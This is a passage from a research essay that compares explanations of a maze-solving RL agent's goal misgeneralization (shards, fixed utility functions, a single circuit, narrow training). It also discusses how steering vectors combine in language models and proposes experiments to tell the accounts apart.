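Whether effects add can also depend on the prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai (*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, 2026) combined task vectors, which change a model's weights rather than its activations. They predicted the combined model's logits by assuming that the effects add. They then measured the interaction as the distance between the predicted and actual output probabilities, relative to the distance between the original and combined models' probabilities. On code prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interaction was 6.0 percentage points larger for the vectors trained on code and safety than for those trained on code and maths. On maths prompts, the difference was only 0.1 points. Weight edits may behave differently from activation edits, but this result is a reason not to generalise from the few mazes in which Mini and colleagues show both vectors at once.

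### The residual stream

Turner noted that the maze agent has no persistent residual stream. Transformers, the networks behind these language models, do have one. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, and the final stream determines the logits. If s is the stream where a researcher adds vectors v and w, and r stands for everything the later layers add, the final stream is

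s + v + w + r(s + v + w)

The steering vectors remain in the residual stream after the last layer, so part of their effect adds up whatever the model has learned. Interactions come from r and from a final step that rescales the stream before the model computes its logits. In the maze agent, the edit passes through further convolutions and pooling, so no unchanged copy of it reaches the output. Additive effects are therefore less surprising in a transformer than in the maze agent, and are weaker evidence that training produced separate influences.

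However, the architecture can't fully explain the additivity. Ma and colleagues also replaced their 16 features with random combinations of them that spanned the same space and had the same total. The unexplained share rose from 2.2% to 12.0% in the Mistral-7B example, and the original features were more additive in all 18 pairings of model and behaviour. Since the later layers were the same, the difference must come from the directions that the autoencoder found.

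Steering vectors are also more likely to interfere with each other in language models, because researchers usually add them to the same residual stream at the same points in the text, whereas the maze vectors often act in separate places.

### Styles, topics and values

Turner's cheese vector tracks the only object that earned the maze agent a reward. Vectors in language models often have no such link to reinforcement. The vectors that worked best in both of Subbiah and colleagues' models included ones for bullet points, formal tone and capital letters for emphasis. A model can change how it writes without changing any goal it might have, so how these vectors combine is weak evidence about shards.

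A steering vector can also be less specific than its label implies. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) describes a test that builds vectors for two rival frameworks using the same method and scores every response for both. A vector that captured its own framework should promote it more than the rival's vector does. As the title indicates, the vectors were interchangeable. If researchers added two such vectors and the effects summed, they might only have applied the same general influence twice.

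The traits that reinforcement most plausibly shaped are hard to study with steering vectors. Zeng and colleagues tested nine traits that help a model carry out tasks, such as resourcefulness and focus on a goal. All nine were already strong in both of their models, and steering barely increased them. They attribute this to the training that turns a language model into an assistant, which usually includes reinforcement learning. Steering had the largest effect on traits that this training doesn't favour, including exaggeration, hallucination and flattery. Addition is best tested with pairs in which both vectors are effective, so the best pairs mostly involve traits that reward probably didn't strengthen.

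## Other explanations of the same results

Turner's team studied the maze agent because of shard theory, and Turner thinks they found shards in it. Many of the results would also make sense if the agent had a single fixed utility function, or if its network couldn't be divided into separate motives. One reader suspected that the mixed behaviour came from unusually narrow training and would disappear with better training.

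### Submodules with varying votes

When a reader of the first write-up asked what the project had to do with shard theory, Turner answered with a list of claims. Besides contextual goals and subshards, the list included the broader claims that it is more useful to think of an agent as having several contextual goals than as optimising a fixed objective, and that researchers can predict from a training process which goals will form. Turner added that he would not have tried the project without the theory, though he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved.

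The maze agent is a poor test of the last claim because Langosco and colleagues had reported the agent's trips to the corner before the project began. The comparison of thirteen networks came closer to testing it. In that comparison, a larger training region did not make agents less sensitive to the cheese's distance from the corner.

Grietzer and Turner suggest describing the agent's decisions as made by coalitions of simple submodules "whose voting-power varies based on context". In training, when a move was clearly towards the cheese and not just towards the corner, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the corner. They suspect that each kind of closeness became a separate factor that favours the cheese in proportion to how close the cheese is. They also suspect that the network learned several versions of each factor, such as one based on straight-line distance and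 one based on the number of steps.

This account fits the regression and explains why the mouse still heads for the upper right when an edit hides the cheese. It fits less well with the finding that adding the cheese vector did not work, since an edit that strengthened the cheese submodules should have made them determine more of the mouse's decisions. Allowing several versions also makes the account hard to refute, because any distance that turns out to matter can count as one of them.

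*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* offers some independent support. Its hypothesis is that many components push for moves. A commenter pointed out that this was basically shard theory, and the author agreed but had not thought of the theory while writing.

### A fixed utility function

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent that maximises it chooses the plan with the highest expected total. In the simplest version for the maze agent, the cheese has a fixed value V₁, the corner has a fixed value V₂, and both count for less the later the mouse reaches them. If the cheese is p steps from the decision square and the corner is q steps away, the agent prefers the cheese when

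V₁ · γᵖ > V₂ · γ^q

where γ is the discount factor per step. Only the difference between p and q matters. Two mazes with the same p and q should therefore produce the same choice even if the straight-line distances differ.

Grietzer and Turner conclude that the effects of straight-line distance seem to rule out this simple function. They are surest about the effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner, which is the opposite of what the function implies. The route from the cheese to the corner is p + q steps long, so if p stays the same and the cheese is further from the corner, q will usually be larger. The corner is then discounted more, so a discounting agent should take the cheese more often, but the mouse takes it less often.

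They also offer a possible rescue, a utility function with four parts:

- On every turn, the agent receives a value that is higher the closer it is to the top-right corner.
- Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant value.
- The agent doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.
- The agent discounts the future.

Suppose the value of a position is 1/(1 + D) per turn, where D is the straight-line distance to the corner in squares, and being at the cheese adds 0.8 per turn. Staying at the corner is then worth 1 per turn. Cheese two squares from the corner is worth 0.33 + 0.8 = 1.13 per turn, so the agent prefers it to the corner. Cheese nine squares away is worth only 0.90, so the agent ignores it. This explanation requires that the agent not know the rules, because otherwise it would know that once it takes the cheese, it stops getting value from being near the corner.

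Discounting is supposed to explain why a longer walk deters the mouse, but the discount factor used in training, 0.999, is too weak for that. If we ignore rewards along the way, the walk to the nearer cheese would have to be about 125 steps longer than the walk to the corner before the mouse preferred the corner. With a factor of 0.98, about six extra steps would be enough. The function therefore needs either much steeper discounting than in training or choices that are very sensitive to small differences in value.

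A utility function of this kind can explain most of the steering results if the edits change what the agent perceives. Subtracting the cheese vector would remove the cheese's bonus, editing channel 55 would move that bonus to another square, and adding the top-right vector would make a better position seem reachable. The early halt in seed 0 is harder to explain, because squares closer to the corner are worth more. The agent would stop early only if the rest of the route first led away from the corner and the agent discounted future utility steeply.

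Grietzer and Turner were "somewhat skeptical" that such functions would hold up in numerical tests, but thought they deserved a fair chance. They thought it clear that no reasonable utility function describes the agent perfectly, so the dispute is about which kind of description approximates it better. They left that comparison for later.

The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices show that fixed values work well as a summary in other maze agents. Their test included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. But scores averaged over many mazes can't show whether an object's value changes as the agent moves.

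### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if its priorities change while it carries out a plan, even though it has learned nothing new. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the maze agent's priorities change in this way within a single maze, depending on where the mouse is. One of the readers who answered Turner's prediction questions described an extreme case, in which the mouse goes to the top right and then sets off for the cheese, but is drawn back once it has left the region and gets stuck somewhere in between.

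In seed 0, the agent goes to the cheese from nearby and to the upper right from elsewhere. This is consistent with fixed values and discounting, because every step towards the cheese also takes the agent further from the corner. Somewhere on the route between the two, such an agent is indifferent, and the arrows of the vector field lead away from that point on both sides. But the discounting again has to be steeper than in training. If the route is 40 steps long and the discount factor is 0.999, the indifference point lies on the route only if the values of the cheese and the corner differ by no more than about 4%.

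Arrows that point towards each other are better evidence of inconsistency. If the mouse moves right from one square and back left from the next, the second move undoes the first. A consistent agent would do this only if it valued staying there for its own sake. The places where the mouse halts before reaching the corner may be examples of such arrows, but a utility function that rewards good positions could also make some of those places worth staying at.

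Data from decision squares cannot show whether the cheese's value to the agent changes during a run, because they cover only one location per maze. Suppose the agent values the cheese more in mazes where it lies near the corner, but that value stays fixed throughout each run. The agent's choices at decision squares would then differ between mazes, even though it was consistent within each one. Grietzer and Turner make this point themselves and recommend using vector fields as evidence, since these show the agent's choice at every square.

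In the regression, the distance between the cheese and the corner stays the same as the mouse moves, so even a strong effect of that distance is compatible with fixed values in each maze. The number of steps to the cheese does change, but ordinary discounting would already make it matter. Neither explanation covers an effect of the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest of the three.

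Even if the agent is consistent, Grietzer and Turner think shards might describe it better. A utility function that set the cheese's value by an odd mixture of distances would look arbitrary, but the same distances make sense as measures of how similar a situation is to training. This argument is about which description is simpler and does not imply that the network contains separate parts.

### One circuit

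In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge describes shards as loosely coupled circuits but also considers two ways a network might lack them. One is the "one-big-circuit" view, in which each reward adjusts the whole network and so slightly changes the probabilities of all actions. The agent can then behave as if it had several motives, although no part of the network corresponds to any of them.

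In the other view, most of the network's computation goes into processing the input. The network first compares the current situation with those that led to reward, then selects an abstract action, such as eating a lollipop, and translates it into movements. Such a network might contain "perceptual shards", each with its own interpretation of the situation, without having competing motives. Millidge notes that brains seem to separate choosing an action from carrying it out in a similar way, with the basal ganglia doing most of the choosing. When Millidge wrote, almost no one had studied the internals of reasonably large networks trained the way the maze agent was.

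The maze results count against the extreme form of the one-big-circuit view. If everything depended on everything else, removing the cheese signal should have damaged the mouse's ability to find its way, and changing a single activation should not have sent it to a chosen square. But all the successful steering edits act on the middle layer, and most of them change where the cheese seems to be or whether there seems to be any. They show that some perceptions are separable, but the later layers could still process them all in one entangled computation.

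This combination fits the shared direction channels that *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found in the last convolutional layer. One could describe the channels' behaviour as pursuing a single goal in the wrong place. On this description, the network has one system for finding the way to its goal, and that system directs the agent to the upper right when the cheese is far from where it was in training.

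An apparent preference can also come entirely from perception. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* studied agents that seemed to prefer an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. After training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes, the researchers concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change the preference.

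The single-goal account does not easily explain why editing channels 42 and 55 has different effects. Perceptual shards could explain the difference, since each could respond differently to the cheese.

### Narrow training

The reader who thought the mixture of goals was fragile predicted that even slightly better training might produce a "pure cheese-finder". This reader believed that distance matters only while the agent fails to reach the cheese in a good share of mazes.

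The reader expected an agent trained with the cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right 5×5 squares to reach the cheese in well over 69% of test mazes, the n=5 agent's rate in the first write-up. Turner was less sure of the rate, but guessed that when the mouse failed, it would take a path that led far to the right and ended either high or low. He leaned towards thinking the agent would have a general tendency to go right, rather than one shard for each corner.

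The reader explained to Turner that DreamerV3's policy network chooses actions based on the learned model's internal state, without searching through possible futures. The reader gave even odds that the algorithm's success rate would exceed 90% and a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. A rate above 99% would have surprised Turner very much. Turner didn't know the algorithm well and gave no odds, but offered to read up on it if they disagreed enough to bet. No one seems to have published a result for DreamerV3 on this task.

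The reader also predicted that, as agents improve, describing them as pursuing a goal would become simpler and more accurate than describing them as bundles of shards, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability. Turner disagreed and offered to bet, naming GPT-4 and people as examples that shards describe better. He also objected to contrasting the two descriptions, because an agent made of shards can still choose actions for their predicted consequences, even though it lacks a search procedure that optimises the same objective in every situation. He thought a deep convolutional network was unlikely to learn an explicit search algorithm, because search is awkward to represent in one.

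*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has since tested the effect of broader training, though not with DreamerV3. It used PPO and a network based on the same design as the maze agent's to train agents in a similar maze, where the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner. The share α of training levels with the cheese elsewhere ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. With ordinary training, agents continued to favour the corner until α reached about 10%.

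Rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent that always goes to the corner. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels are exceptions. The agent loses at most 1 in each exceptional level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If α is 1%, training that stops within 2% of the optimum may leave the habit in place.

The researchers then tried methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the exceptional levels, so these methods repeat them more often. All of the methods produced agents that went to the cheese when α was 1%. The most advanced one, which used the exact best possible reward, did so at every α above zero that they tried.

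These results partly support both sides. Broader or better-chosen training can remove the corner habit, as the reader predicted, but with ordinary training a slight change was not enough. A pure cheese-finder is also compatible with shard theory. Turner suggested that scattering the cheese across the maze might produce a "global cheese-shard", so that training would not show which view is right.

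*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* offers what it calls a wild guess about how narrow training leaves two tendencies behind. The mouse may first have learned to go to the top-right corner and then shifted towards the cheese. Training may have stopped once the mouse reached the cheese every time, before the old goal was gone. This would explain where the pull towards the corner came from, but not whether it is a separate shard, part of a utility function or a fallback in a single circuit.

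The reader asked what would happen if someone subtracted the cheese vector from a mouse that always finds the cheese. The mouse would head for the upper right if an unnoticed pull toward that corner remained, but it might wander or stand still if the pull was gone.

### Where the accounts disagree

Most of the published experiments show the mouse going where all of these accounts would send it. Three other measurements could separate them.

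| Measurement | Shards | Fixed utility function | One goal in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows that lead towards each other | Possible on any square | Only where staying has value | Possible if the inferred goal shifts as the mouse moves |
| Value output where the mouse ignores the cheese | Can rise towards the cheese | No clear prediction | Rises towards the corner |
| Late edits that remove the corner pull | Can spare the approach to cheese in the training region | No clear prediction | Damage that approach too |

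The value output is informative because the training algorithm fitted it to actual reward, which only the cheese provided. A researcher could place the mouse one step along each branch and compare the two value estimates. If the estimate is higher on the way to the corner, the network predicts that the reward is in the corner. If it is higher on the way to the cheese and the mouse still goes to the corner, the mouse's moves contradict the network's own estimate. Turner asked readers how often the agent's most likely move would be the one with the highest estimate. One reader gave a 65% chance that they would match at 95% or more of decision squares, and another gave 15%. Mini and colleagues do not report the answer.

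Researchers have already run half of a test for the late layers by setting channel 121 to zero, which helped the mouse reach cheese in the bottom-right corner. Repeating the edit with cheese in the training region would show whether the channel's push towards the corner can be removed without harming the approach to cheese. A researcher would also have to try groups of channels, because information about the cheese's location is spread over many of them.

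The interaction contrast is less useful for choosing between the accounts, because an agent with a single goal can also produce a contrast of zero. Suppose the network has learned that the goal is three times as likely to be in the top-right corner as on a certain square on the left. Seeing cheese on the left square then multiplies the odds in favour of that square by twelve. The combined odds are four to one for the left square, and on a logarithmic scale the two influences add: −1.10 + 2.48 = 1.39, allowing for rounding. If the mouse chose its moves in proportion to these odds, past experience and visible cheese would have perfectly additive effects, although both would be evidence about the location of one goal.
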